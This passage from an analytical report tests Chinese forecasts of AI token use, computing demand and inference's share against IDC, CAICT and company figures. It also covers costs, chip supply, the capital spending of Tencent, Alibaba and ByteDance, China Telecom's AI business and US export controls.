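This calculation combines two reports whose researchers may have used different definitions. It also assumes that agents use the same share of China's tokens in both years. If their share rose from half in 2026 to 90 percent in 2030, agents' tokens would rise 630-fold and tokens per agent about 16-fold. If the share rose from a quarter to 90 percent, tokens per agent would rise about 32-fold.

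The daily token use per agent looks stranger than its growth. If agents used all of this year's tokens, each would use 55 million a day, equal to 54 thirty-step runs. In 2030, each would use almost 490 million a day. A customer-service system for a whole bank could plausibly use that many, but one person's assistant could not. IT Home IT之家 (2026), citing a study by the China Internet Network Information Center, reported that China has more than 700 million users of generative AI. That is about 140 users for every active agent. The agent count probably treats a deployed system as one agent however many people it serves. In that case, the nine-fold rise in tokens per agent could mean longer runs, more runs or more users per agent.

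The worldwide numbers fit this count well. CCTV's unnamed research firm is almost certainly IDC, which also forecasts 2.216 billion active agents worldwide by 2030. The September assessment has the same total, and 79.4 million for 2026, which matches CCTV's "nearly 80 million". The number of agents would grow 28-fold from 2026 to 2030, or 130 percent a year. IDC's own rate is 139 percent, probably because it starts in 2025, from a base of about 28 million. The Chinese and worldwide counts probably share a definition, since they appear side by side in one report. If so, China's share would grow from 6 percent this year to 9 percent in 2030.

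But the agent counts don't fit the institute's token forecast nearly as well. If China has 9 percent of the world's agents in 2030 and uses 3.5 × 10¹⁹ tokens, and agents elsewhere use as many tokens each, the world total would be about 3.9 × 10²⁰, some 270 times the Goldman Sachs forecast. Chinese agents might use more tokens than others, though hardly enough to explain the gap. The nine-fold figure is best read as a rough illustration, since the institute may have assumed a different number of agents.

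### Whether the growth can continue

The forecast growth of 4.3-fold a year is close to recent rates. Official daily token use rose 40 percent from the end of 2025 to March 2026, which would be 3.8-fold over a full year. Doubao, the largest single series, grew more than tenfold in the year to June 2026, but its growth from March to June works out at about fivefold a year. Official daily use grew faster earlier, about tenfold during 2024 and nearly a hundredfold during 2025, but it started from almost nothing, and wider coverage may account for part of the increase.

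Recent growth is thus near the rate the institute's forecast requires, and a 4.3-fold rise in 2027 would not be surprising. Sustaining that rate through 2030 is harder. If use tripled every year, the total would rise 81-fold to about 8,100 quadrillion, not far above iiMedia's forecast. If use doubled every year, the total would rise only 16-fold.

New users can account for little of the 350-fold rise. More than half the population already uses generative AI, so the number of users can't double. Use per person would therefore have to grow at least 175-fold, including whatever agents do on people's behalf without being asked each time.

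Cost is the larger constraint. IDC expects China's model-as-a-service providers to earn about 18.6 billion yuan from their 40 quadrillion tokens this year, or roughly 0.47 yuan per million tokens. At that price, the tokens in the 2030 forecast would cost 16 trillion yuan. That is more than a tenth of China's GDP, which is now about 140 trillion yuan a year, judging by the statistics bureau's first-half figures.

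Goldman Sachs estimates that the cost of computing a token is falling by 60 to 70 percent a year. If prices fell as fast for four years, the 2030 bill would be between 130 billion and 420 billion yuan, which looks affordable. If they fell by only 40 percent a year, it would be about 2 trillion. The forecast therefore depends on token prices continuing to fall steeply until 2030, because customers will not multiply their spending 350-fold. According to IDC, over 60 percent of leading Chinese companies have begun to use generative AI in core business processes, and more than 30 percent of those already can't control what their model calls cost. IDC recommends separate token budgets, which would give managers a reason to cut wasteful runs.

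Chip supply could also limit growth. China's AI computing capacity at the end of June was 2.8 times its level a year earlier, according to a state planning commission briefing that Webull reposted. The Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that capacity grew 50.9 percent in the first half of 2026, which is equivalent to 2.3-fold growth a year. If capacity keeps growing at that pace while tokens grow 4.3-fold a year, each unit of computing power will have to process almost twice as many tokens each year as it did the year before.

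## From tokens to computing power, and the split between training and inference

Rao forecasts nearly tenfold annual growth in computing power and an 80 percent share for inference by 2029. Testing these forecasts requires an estimate of how much computation a token takes, which depends on the model, the length of the context, and whether the model is processing input or generating output.

### From a token to a number of chips

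A model's parameters are the numbers that its developers adjust during training. To process a token, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, so N parameters take about 2N operations. Many large models use only some of their parameters, called active parameters, for each token, and N then counts only those. Kimi-K2, one of the models in the bug-fixing tests described earlier, has about a trillion parameters, of which about 32 billion are active.

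With 30 billion active parameters, a token takes 60 billion operations, and this year's forecast of 10¹⁷ tokens takes

10¹⁷ × 2 × (3 × 10¹⁰) = 6 × 10²⁷ operations

A modern AI chip can do around 10¹⁵ operations a second at top speed. At 30 percent of that speed, it does about 9.5 × 10²¹ in a year, so China would need about 630,000 such chips running day and night.

China probably has several times that much computing power. IDC and the Chinese AI server maker Inspur, whose September report counted 4.95 million active agents in China, expect the country to have 2,576.5 exaflops of AI computing capacity this year, according to China Daily's *Nation's AI rise seen boosting intelligent computing power* (2026). One exaflops is 10¹⁸ operations a second, so the 630,000 chips would account for about 630 exaflops, a quarter of the total. Inspur gains from optimistic forecasts, but other figures point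 to a similar amount. CAICT 中国信通院 (2025), in *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025年）*, counted 788 exaflops at the end of June 2025. If capacity then grew 2.8-fold in a year, as the state planning commission reported, it reached about 2,200 exaflops by June 2026.

The 2N rule leaves out the work of comparing each new token with the tokens already in the context. For a model with 60 layers, each about 4,000 numbers wide, this takes roughly a million operations per earlier token. At the 63,000 tokens of context that the thirty-step software repair reached, the comparison adds about 60 billion operations, which doubles the computation per token. At half a million tokens, a new token would take nine times as much computation as the rule predicts. Some newer models reduce this work by comparing each new token with only a selection of the earlier ones.

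### Reading, writing and idle chips

When a model reads, all the text is available at once. The chip can fetch the parameters from its memory once and apply them to thousands of tokens together, so its calculation speed limits how fast the model reads. The model writes one token at a time because each token depends on the one before, and the chip has to fetch the active parameters again for every token. If those parameters take up 30 gigabytes and the memory delivers 3,000 gigabytes a second, the model can write at most 100 tokens a second for a single user, which uses 0.6 percent of the chip's calculation speed.

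Providers get around this by serving many users at once, so that one fetch of the parameters produces a token for each of them. This works less well for agents, because each agent's long context has its own stored intermediate results, which the chip also has to fetch and usually can't share between users. CAICT likewise says that training needs raw calculation most of all, while inference needs large memory and fast data links.

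Operations per second are therefore a poor measure of what a chip can do for agents. Li (2026), writing for the research group Epoch AI, proposes an index that also includes memory and communication between chips in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. Li then applied the index to chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while total operations per second grew 2.6-fold, so each operation per second could support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before.

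Caching changes the number of chips even more. If all of this year's tokens came from runs like the thirty-step repair, China would need about 85,000 chips instead of 630,000. In that run, the model reads only 63,000 of the 1.03 million tokens afresh and writes 7,500. The estimate assumes that chips read at 30 percent of their top speed and write at 3 percent, so writing a token takes as much chip time as reading ten. Writing would take up more than half of the chips' time, although it produces less than 1 percent of the tokens. The true number of chips would be somewhat higher, since they still have to fetch the cached results and compare new tokens with them.

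*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a test of AI chips that uses long coding runs with similarly heavy caching. It reports that long agent runs now dominate the traffic of commercial inference services.

Idle chips, by contrast, raise the estimate. CAICT found that even in training, using 40 to 50 percent of a cluster's top speed counts as good. It also found that use varies widely between China's AI data centres, with particular room for improvement at those built by local governments and state investors. If chips averaged 10 percent of their top speed over the year, the original estimate would rise from 630,000 chips to 1.9 million. The same 10¹⁷ tokens could need anywhere from 85,000 to 1.9 million chips.

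Better software can lower the top of that range. One of CAICT's examples comes from China Telecom's Guangdong branch, which used a testing and tuning platform developed by the China Telecom Research Institute. Engineers ran a large DeepSeek model on Huawei chips and, among other changes, put reading and writing on separate chips and managed the cache better. Each chip then processed 2.5 to 4.3 times as many tokens as before. Rao's colleagues therefore know from their own work that the number of tokens can grow much faster than the hardware that processes them.

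### Whether demand can grow tenfold a year

The Chinese phrase for the growth rate, 平均每年将增长近10倍, can mean that computing demand grows each year *to* nearly ten times its previous level or, read strictly, *by* nearly ten times, to almost eleven times that level. Even on the lower reading, which is more favourable to the forecast, computing demand would grow much faster than the institute itself forecasts for tokens.

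| Period | Computing demand, tenfold a year | Tokens, 4.3-fold a year | Rise in computing per token to make up the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 100-fold | 19-fold | 5-fold |
| Three years | 1,000-fold | 81-fold | 12-fold |

A 1,000-fold rise in three years exceeds the 350-fold rise in tokens that Rao expects over four years. If the amount of computing per token stayed the same, China would be using 10²⁰ tokens a year by 2029, almost three times the forecast for 2030.

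IDC and Inspur expect far slower growth in supply. They forecast that China will have 10,524.3 exaflops in 2030, 4.1 times this year's capacity, or growth of about 42 percent a year. They expect a modest shortfall worldwide. Economic Daily's *智能体规模化运行推高算力需求* (2026) reports their estimate that supply met 79 percent of the world's demand for AI computing in 2024, and will meet 71 percent in 2027 and 77 percent in 2030. If China's demand grew tenfold a year while its capacity followed their forecast, capacity would meet about 0.3 percent of demand by 2029, even if it met all demand today.

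Worldwide, capacity is growing faster than that, but still far less than tenfold. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that the new capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

The supply of computing power does not have to grow as fast as token use. On IDC and Inspur's capacity forecast, each unit of computing power would have to process 86 times as many tokens in 2030 as in 2026 to meet Rao's token forecast. If inference's share of capacity rose from a quarter, as in the simple estimate above, to 80 percent, each unit used for inference would have to process 26 times as many, an increase of about 2.3-fold a year. In Li's index, hardware alone gave a 1.8-fold gain in one year, and the tuning in Guangdong gave a further one-time gain of at least 2.5-fold. Chinese chips may not improve as fast as those in Li's data. Even so, a 350-fold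 rise in tokens is easier to reconcile with the expected supply than a 1,000-fold rise in computing demand.

IDC and Inspur also forecast that China's token use will grow at a compound rate of 3,499.3 percent a year from 2026 to 2030. This figure is hard to use because it implies a 1.7-million-fold rise over four years, and each unit of computing power would have to process about 400,000 times as many tokens. The percentage may instead describe growth over the whole period. Token use would then rise 36-fold by 2030, which is much more believable, but the number of Chinese agents would rise 40-fold, so each agent would use slightly fewer tokens than today. That contradicts their argument that agents are taking on longer and more complicated tasks.

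### What could close the gap

Token growth could be concentrated in the early years. If token use rose tenfold in 2027 and tenfold again in 2028, it would only have to rise another 3.5-fold by 2030 to reach Rao's total, and a third tenfold year would overshoot it. Zhou Zhengang, a vice-president of IDC, expects a roughly similar pattern. He told Economic Daily that agents are spreading fastest this year and next, mainly in coding and office work, and that finance, manufacturing, health care and education will follow. But the official count and ByteDance's figures were growing only about four- to fivefold a year in the first half of 2026, so the annual multiple would have to double almost at once.

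Larger models would raise the amount of computing per token. To make up the whole difference, the average number of active parameters would have to rise from 30 billion to 160 billion within two years, or to 370 billion within three. Developers have mostly avoided this by adding to the total number of parameters while keeping the active share small, because the computing needed for each token rises with the number of active parameters.

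In a longer context, each new token takes more calculation because the model has to compare it with more text, but a larger share of the tokens comes from the cache. Doubling the thirty-step repair to sixty steps, for example, would cut the share of input that needs fresh processing from about 6 percent to 3 percent. A shift from chatbots to agents can therefore raise the token count much faster than the amount of calculation, whereas the tenfold forecast holds only if calculation grows faster than tokens.

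Video is a better candidate. A common type of video model starts with random noise and refines the whole clip over dozens of passes, so each token can take dozens of times as much calculation as in a text model of the same size. If video made up a tenth of all tokens and took 50 passes, the average token would need almost six times as much calculation as with text alone. That would be enough to close the two-year gap if this year's total contained no video. But Chinese companies already generate a lot of video, so its share would have to rise by considerably more than ten percentage points, or the models would have to use much more calculation per token.

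The forecast covers all computing power, so training could also contribute. But according to CCTV Finance 央视财经, Rao attributes the growth to agents and expects inference to far exceed training. CAICT estimates that the computation needed to train leading models grows 4.1-fold a year. If all training grew at that rate, inference would have to grow more than tenfold for the total to grow tenfold.

A simpler explanation is that "nearly tenfold" describes the whole two to three years. Demand would then grow 2.2- to 3.2-fold a year, close to the recent growth in China's capacity. The words 平均每年 ("on average each year") count against this reading, as does the Shanghai Securities News summary relayed by 华尔街见闻, which gives the right annual rate for tokens but still gives a tenfold annual rate for computing. However, CCTV's rate for tokens was almost three times too high, so a second mistake of this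 kind would not be surprising. If the forecast does mean tenfold a year, it is probably too high, and only a very large shift towards video would come close to justifying it.

### Falling costs

AI is also becoming much more efficient. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or roughly 13-fold a year. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, repeats one of Roodman's examples. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 per question. In mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna got about the same score for $0.0004 per question.

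The rate depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 24.5-fold a year for one set of mathematics problems and only 3.2-fold for another. Thirteenfold is an average over a small number of tests, and the rate for ordinary office work may differ.

Cheaper hardware explains only a small part of the decline. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, say the price of AI performance is falling six times faster than the price of computing. They seem to be comparing exponential rates, in which case computing becomes about 1.5 times cheaper each year. The remaining 8.5-fold gain comes from smaller models, better software, better use of the chips and perhaps lower profit margins. Much of this gain comes from using fewer operations to produce the same answer.

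If the whole 8.5-fold gain came from needing less computing per job, customers would have to order 85 times as many jobs of the same difficulty for demand for computing to grow tenfold in a year. In practice they would also move to harder jobs and stronger models. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) notes that Roodman's figures hold performance fixed and do not measure an average price. A company that always buys the newest model may therefore see its bill go up.

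When each job needs less computing, total demand for computing can rise or fall, depending on how many more jobs people order. If the computing needed for a job falls by half and people order three times as many jobs, total computing rises by half. If they order only one and a half times as many, it falls by a quarter. Economists call the increase the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines increased Britain's use of coal.

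Agents can produce either outcome. ZTE's warehouse agent prepares for one morning shift each night, so making it cheaper would not make it run more often. But a programmer might let a cheaper agent try three repairs at once and keep the best, or have it check every file in a project instead of one. New uses can also appear once the price is low enough. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* argues that such uses raise total spending, and suggests jobs such as reading every scientific paper on a topic.

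Some evidence suggests that demand rises as prices fall. IDC estimates that tokens from leading Chinese models cost between a tenth and a sixth as much as those from foreign rivals, and links the low price to heavy use. The corporate token use it tracks in China grew nearly 20-fold in a year. Better models and the arrival of agents must account for part of that growth, so the effect of price alone is smaller.

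Spending by the leading American developers supports the same conclusion. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's is growing threefold. If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing each year, the amount Anthropic can buy grows about sixfold a year and the amount OpenAI can buy grows about four and a half times. Efficiency has not reduced these companies' demand. But even they are well short of tenfold growth, and that rate would be harder for a whole country to reach because it includes many slower-moving companies.

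### The 80 percent forecast

The coverage calls the 80 percent 市场占比, or market share, which most naturally means a share of money. It could also mean a share of chips or of operations, and these can differ a great deal. For example, if inference took up 80 percent of chip time, but its chips averaged 10 percent of their top speed while training chips averaged 45 percent, inference would perform only 47 percent of the operations. Its share of spending would be different again, because data centres can use cheaper, specialised chips for less urgent inference, according to CAICT.

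The current split between training and inference is also unclear. CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告（2026年）* (2026) puts training at more than 70 percent of current demand and predicts that inference will exceed 70 percent in future. A footnote to that sentence cites an IDC forecast that inference would already make up 72.6 percent of China's AI computing in 2025. Another IDC figure in the footnote puts inference at 62.2 percent of computing in the cloud in 2026. CAICT and IDC may be measuring different things, but the footnote doesn't explain the conflict.

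How bold Rao's forecast is depends on inference's starting share. The table below treats each estimate as the share in 2026 and assumes that inference reaches 80 percent in 2029. It also assumes that all training grows 4.1-fold a year, although CAICT's figure covers only the leading models.

| Inference share in 2026 | Growth in inference per year | Growth in total computing per year |
|---|---|---|
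| 30 percent (CAICT's text) | 8.6-fold | 6.2-fold |
| 50 percent (an even split) | 6.5-fold | 5.6-fold |
| 72.6 percent (IDC) | 4.7-fold | 4.6-fold |

If IDC is right, inference only has to grow slightly faster than training, and 80 percent is a cautious forecast. If the CAICT text is right, inference has to grow more than twice as fast as training every year. Total computing does not grow tenfold in any of the three cases.

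Companies can do more training even as its share of total computing falls. If total computing rises from 100 units to 10,000 and training's share drops from 50 percent to 20 percent, training still grows 40-fold, from 50 units to 2,000. If total computing grew tenfold a year for three years, the same drop in share would mean that training grew 400-fold, or more than sevenfold a year. If training grew only 4.1-fold a year, inference would end up with about 97 percent of the total. Rao's two forecasts are therefore consistent only if training also grows extraordinarily fast.

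The 80 percent forecast looks sound even without the tenfold one. CAICT says Meta trained Llama 3 in 54 days on about 16,000 chips of roughly the speed assumed earlier. A year of inference on 630,000 chips would use as much chip time as about 270 such training runs, or 36 under the estimate with heavy caching. Developers also run many experiments, and newer models take more computing to train than Llama 3 did, so these numbers don't give inference's share of all computing. But they show how quickly everyday use can overtake the computing needed to train a model.

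Other Chinese observers expect the same change. An article carried by Xinhua in October describes inference as replacing training as the main use of computing worldwide in the age of agents. That month, CAICT published a study of computing infrastructure for token services, which covers policy, regional layout, technology and the related industry, according to 第一财经's *中国信通院规划所发布《面向词元（Token）服务的智算基础设施发展研究报告（2026年）》* (2026). The announcement gives no inference share to compare with Rao's. In earlier work, CAICT judges a training centre by the size and stability of its clusters, and an inference centre by how many tokens it produces per second and how long users wait.

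### Where training ends and inference begins

Reinforcement learning makes training and inference hard to separate. A model attempts a task, often many times, and a program or another model scores the attempts. Developers then adjust the first model's parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. For an agent, one attempt may be an entire software repair, including its searches, edits and tests. These attempts use the same kind of computing as serving a customer, but their purpose is to improve the model.

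Generating them can also take up most of the chip time. Producing a token takes about 2N operations and training on it takes about 6N, so generation accounts for only a quarter of the operations. But if chips run at 3 percent of their top speed when generating and 40 percent when training, generation takes 82 percent of the time. Developers may discard some attempts before training on them, which raises generation's share further.

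Inference's share of computing can depend heavily on how researchers classify the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning. In a hypothetical country, serving customers takes 60 percent of chip time and training takes 40 percent, half of it for reinforcement learning. Generating attempts takes four fifths of that half, or 16 percent of the total. Inference is then 60 percent of chip time when classified by purpose and 76 percent when classified by method. A forecast of 80 percent would be 4 percentage points away by method, but 20 points away by purpose.

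CAICT's 2025 report attributes 90 to 99 percent of the computation for training a large model to the first stage, in which the model learns from a vast collection of text. That share falls as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning falls between training and inference, as does using one model to write practice material for the next. Epoch AI's spending figures for OpenAI and Anthropic cover all their computing without dividing it into training and inference, and anyone who tried to divide it would have to decide how to classify this work.

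Hardware for training and inference is only partly interchangeable. Zhou told Economic Daily that much of the world's existing capacity was built for training and suits agents poorly, because they need high throughput and room to store long contexts. If so, the 2,576.5 exaflops would overstate the capacity China can offer agents. CAICT is more optimistic about sharing hardware between the two. It describes data centres that use training chips with large memories for inference, or that switch chips between training and inference as demand changes during the day.

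Inspur's chief AI strategist, Liu Jun, instead divides the market into computing that extends what AI can do and computing that supplies AI in quantity, according to Xinhua. The first kind includes training very large models and running inference on difficult problems, while the second runs everyday agents in places such as factories and hospitals. Inspur sells a machine for each. It claims that the machine for the first kind takes 5.85 milliseconds per token with the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, and that the machine for the second produces ten times as many tokens for the same investment. An agent working on a hard research problem would count as inference in Rao's forecast, but it would probably run on the same kind of machine as a training job.

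## Who pays for and supplies the computing power

Most of the money for China's AI computing comes from a few internet companies and the state-owned carriers. CCTV put leading technology companies' capital spending on AI at nearly 600 billion yuan (about $89 billion) in 2026, or more than 10 percent of all investment in China. The amount is plausible, but the true percentage is far lower.

### The share of national investment

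The National Bureau of Statistics counts spending on buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets as fixed-asset investment. China's fixed-asset investment was 36.48 trillion yuan in the first ten months of 2026, down 8.1 percent from a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *China's fixed-asset investment down 8.1 pct in first 10 months* (2026). If November and December match the monthly average, the year's total will be about 43.8 trillion yuan, and 600 billion yuan will be 1.4 percent of it.

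The 600 billion yuan would exceed 10 percent only if the total were below 6 trillion yuan, an amount China invests in about seven weeks. CCTV may have meant a narrower total, so the table lists several possibilities. The sector figures come from 中金在线's *2026年1—10月份全国固定资产投资基本情况* (2026), a copy of the bureau's release.

| Total for comparison | First ten months, trillion yuan | Scaled to a full year | 600 billion yuan as a share |
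|---|---|---|---|
| All fixed-asset investment | 36.5 | 43.8 | 1.4 percent |
| Services | 21.5 | 25.9 | 2.3 percent |
| Industry and construction | 14.2 | 17.1 | 3.5 percent |
| Equipment and tools | about 7.3 | about 8.7 | about 7 percent |

The equipment total is an estimate. 第一财经 reports that purchases of equipment and tools rose 8.9 percent and added 1.5 percentage points to the growth of total investment. These purchases therefore made up about 17 percent (1.5/8.9) of last year's total investment. Because total investment has since shrunk, their share is now about 20 percent.

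Equipment is the closest match, since servers make up much of AI spending, but even that comparison gives less than 10 percent. Investment in information services might be a better comparison, but the bureau's spokesman, Fu Linghui, gave only its growth rate, 20.5 percent. The simplest explanation is a misplaced decimal point, because "over 1 percent" would be correct.

Even 1.4 percent is probably a little high. A company's capital expenditure can include data centres abroad and advance payments for equipment that hasn't arrived, neither of which adds to investment in China this year. The share is rising quickly, though. Investment in internet and related services grew 48.4 percent in the first ten months while total investment fell.

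### What the companies are spending

Tencent's capital expenditure was 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter, up 527 percent from a year earlier, according to 东方财富网's *资本开支814亿、同比增527%* (2026). It was 166.2 billion yuan for the first nine months, according to an article labelled as AI-written (商业案例课, *腾讯砸重金搞AI布局，其他互联网大厂该怎么应对？*, 2026). Alibaba spent 67.8 billion yuan in the second quarter and 50.5 billion in the third (Rao Fuying 饶富英, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*, 2026).

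If both companies spend as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, their combined spending will reach about 416 billion yuan, excluding Alibaba's first quarter. That leaves at most 184 billion yuan of CCTV's total for ByteDance, Baidu and everyone else.

ByteDance alone may spend much more than that. The company is privately held, so its plans are known mainly through leaks. In May, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reported one increase. By September the company was considering spending up to $70 billion for the year, more than double its 2025 total, according to TMTPost 钛媒体's *字节跳动将获得约296亿美元银团贷款* (2026). That is about 470 billion yuan, which would bring the three companies' combined spending to almost 890 billion. CCTV's figure was a reasonable estimate in September but now looks low, unless ByteDance spends much less than $70 billion or the estimate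 excluded spending abroad. Even 890 billion yuan would be only 2 percent of national fixed-asset investment.

Some of the extra spending is due to higher prices. Alibaba attributed the rise in its spending to new capacity, more expensive chip components and more purchases of CPUs, the ordinary processors in any server. It needs more CPUs because agents use them for tasks such as running software tests and searching databases, while the models themselves run on AI chips.

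Tencent's total includes unusually large advance payments. 华尔街见闻 reported that the company's managers told investors they had signed the long-term contracts they wanted and that these payments would fall.

The companies no longer pay for all of this out of current income. Alibaba's free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, was minus 34.5 billion yuan in the third quarter, and in August the company sold HK$80 billion of new shares to fund AI. According to Ding Yu 丁禹 (2026), in *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？*, ByteDance arranged a $29.6 billion loan, nearly 50% more than it first sought. The loan is officially for general corporate purposes. Ding also cites reports that ByteDance may spend as much as $100 billion on AI next year.

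Tencent and Alibaba expect spending to stop rising before 2030. Tencent's managers think cash spending is near its peak and will fluctuate around that level through 2027 before falling. Alibaba expects its heaviest investment in 2027 and the first half of 2028. If they are right, growth in computing power after that will have to come mostly from cheaper and better chips.

American companies spend far more. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect capital expenditure of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That is about eight times CCTV's figure for China, or five and a half times the higher estimate of 890 billion yuan. Amazon alone expects to spend $220 billion, more than either Chinese estimate. The American totals include spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but that can't explain a gap this large.

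Stan compares China with the European Union, which plans up to seven large AI data centres, called gigafactories, by mid-2028. About 1 billion euros of the 30 billion euro budget is committed, and Stan calculates that Chinese technology companies spend 1 billion euros on AI about every five days. The full budget, if raised, would equal about five months of their spending. This compares one public programme with an entire industry, and leaves out what private companies are building in Europe.

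### What China Telecom sells

The institute's parent company earns most of its money from telecommunications. In the first three quarters of 2026, phone, broadband and other communications services brought in 313.1 billion yuan of its 359.3 billion in service revenue, according to Caixin. The remaining 46.2 billion came from a category the company calls intelligent revenue.

AI services are a much smaller business. They earned just over 8 billion yuan in the ten months to October, about 2 percent of service revenue, but grew by more than 70 percent. An AI-generated summary attached to Caixin's *China Telecom to Boost AI Spending Amid Capex Cut and Slowing Growth* (2026) gives AI-related revenue of 12.3 billion yuan for 2025. That figure must be based on a wider definition, since growth of more than 70 percent implies that AI services earned less than 5 billion yuan in the same ten months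 of last year.

The company has a strong reason to want a new source of growth. Its total revenue rose only 0.1 percent in 2025, according to the same summary.

China Telecom's main asset in AI is its data centres. Its chairman, Ke Ruiwen, told a conference in July that it has more than 900, with a combined power capacity of nearly 8 gigawatts, according to TMTPost. The company rents out space and computing power, runs the Tianyi cloud service, and operates a platform called Xirang that directs jobs to data centres around the country. Its centre in Kunming has 4,000 racks and is meant to serve South and Southeast Asia as well as China, according to Xinhua.

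It also sells access to models through TokenHub, a service that offers smaller companies more than 140 models on demand. Ke said on 4 December that TokenHub had more than 70,000 customers and had handled over 200 trillion tokens in total, according to the Securities Times 证券时报's *中国电信将超前布局6G关键技术 建设面向AI的新一代AIDC* (2026). The company also sells the monthly token packages described earlier. China Mobile has two top-level offices for the same business, one for computing power and one for tokens.

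Ke says the company produces tokens in its data centres, distributes them over its network and puts them to use in applications. Distribution means choosing a suitable model and data centre for each customer's request, which resembles what carriers already do with calls and data.

TeleAgent, China Telecom's own agent, does office work such as data analysis and financial administration. Five months after launch, it had more than 3 million users and was using over 3 trillion tokens a day. The company's total for October was over 120 trillion tokens. At 3 trillion a day, TeleAgent would have used 93 trillion that month, or about three quarters of the total. Its share may have been smaller, because Ke didn't say which period the daily average covered, and TeleAgent may have grown since October.

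Users average about a million tokens a day each, almost exactly the number used in one of the thirty-step software repairs described earlier. That is a lot for an ordinary office assistant. A small number of heavy users, or automatic jobs inside the company, may account for most of it. China Telecom's staff use AI widely. For example, AI writes 74 percent of the group's new code, according to IT168's *中国电信柯瑞文：智云筑基 智惠新程* (2026). Ke did not say how many of TeleAgent's users are employees or how many pay.

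Tokens probably account for little of China Telecom's AI revenue. At the average price implied by IDC's figures, about 0.47 yuan per million, October's 120 trillion tokens would be worth about 56 million yuan, while the company earns around 800 million yuan a month from AI services. Even if it charged several times the average price, most of that revenue would have to come from something else, such as building systems for large customers or renting out computing power.

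### What the company's interest implies

China Telecom would benefit if customers, investors and officials believed the institute's forecasts. Tenfold growth in demand for computing would justify building more data centres. It would also suit a carrier if inference made up a large share of that demand, because inference can run at many smaller sites close to users, and carriers already have such sites.

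This is a reason to check the forecasts, as the earlier sections did, but it doesn't show that the researchers inflated them. The forecasts of 80 percent for inference and tenfold growth in computing both suit the company, but only the second looks much too high, while the first looks sound. JPMorgan and iiMedia also expect rapid growth in tokens, though much less than the institute does.

China Telecom's own growth may also have made a national forecast of rapid growth seem cautious to its researchers. Ke said that the company's monthly token use had grown 15-fold since the start of the year, but most of that growth came from TeleAgent, a new product that started at zero. Without TeleAgent, October's total would have been about 27 trillion tokens, roughly three and a half times the level at the start of the year. The company is also a small part of the market. Its token use was under 4 trillion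 a day in October, while CCTV's finance channel put the national total above 500 trillion a day in June.

China Telecom can also raise its own token count. According to Caixin, it plans to sell phones and other devices on a large scale only if they connect to its agent, TeleAgent. More people would then use TeleAgent, whether or not they had asked for an agent.

China Telecom planned capital expenditure of 73 billion yuan for 2026, 9.2 percent less than in 2025. According to Caixin's summary, computing power accounts for 35 percent of that, or about 25.6 billion yuan, which is 26 percent more than in 2025. The company is moving money from its network to AI, but the increase is modest compared with the nearly tenfold annual growth in demand that its researchers expect.

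China Telecom's latest orders suggest more confidence. On 16 November it invited bids for 5,248 AI servers at a maximum price of 25.8 billion yuan including tax, according to Caixin. The order could cost as much as the company's whole computing budget for 2026, although it may spread the payments over more than one year.

### American export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese developers found a legal way around this by renting computing power abroad. A company in Beijing could train a model on Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre without importing them.

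An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 limits this by requiring a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Projects in Southeast Asia have already run into difficulty, and Nvidia has suspended shipments of AI servers to four Asian countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, according to 中财网's *AI工程化提速 国内超节点采购翻倍扩容* (2026). The brief item doesn't name its source for the suspension.

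The rule could slow the release of new models. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas chips. That is the worst case, and Moonshot has reason to warn about it, but the estimate suggests that at least one leading developer still relies heavily on foreign chips for training.

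Alibaba also expects the new controls to hurt its business. On the day the rule took effect, its chief executive, Wu Yongming, told investors that the company might lower its long-term targets for computing power and overall investment. It expects its cloud business to grow by 30 to 45 percent in the next financial year, below the market forecast of more than 50 percent. Tencent's managers expect no major effect on cloud revenue, because their cloud mainly runs inference for efficient models, which they say Chinese chips can handle.

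### How far Chinese chips can replace foreign ones

Weaker chips can handle inference more easily than training. For inference, a provider can split its users among many separate groups of chips, so a slow group delays only its own users. In training, thousands of chips work on the same model and constantly exchange results, so a slow connection or a broken chip can hold up all the others.

Chinese suppliers therefore sell supernodes, in which fast links join many AI chips so that they work almost like one large machine. Baidu's next one will connect 1,024 cards, each a board carrying an AI chip and its memory. According to a Huachuang Securities research note cited by Xinhua, joining chips this way partly makes up for the limits of each chip. However, using more chips to do the same work takes more links, space and electricity.

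Tencent has made the strongest claims for Chinese chips at inference. Its managers said that a surprisingly small number of them could run inference very effectively, and that the company now produces far more tokens on these chips than they would have thought possible a year ago. China Telecom's engineers in Guangdong at least doubled the output of each Huawei chip by tuning it, which supports Tencent's claims. However, Tencent was speaking to investors worried about the new controls, and it gave no chip or token numbers that would allow a comparison with Nvidia.

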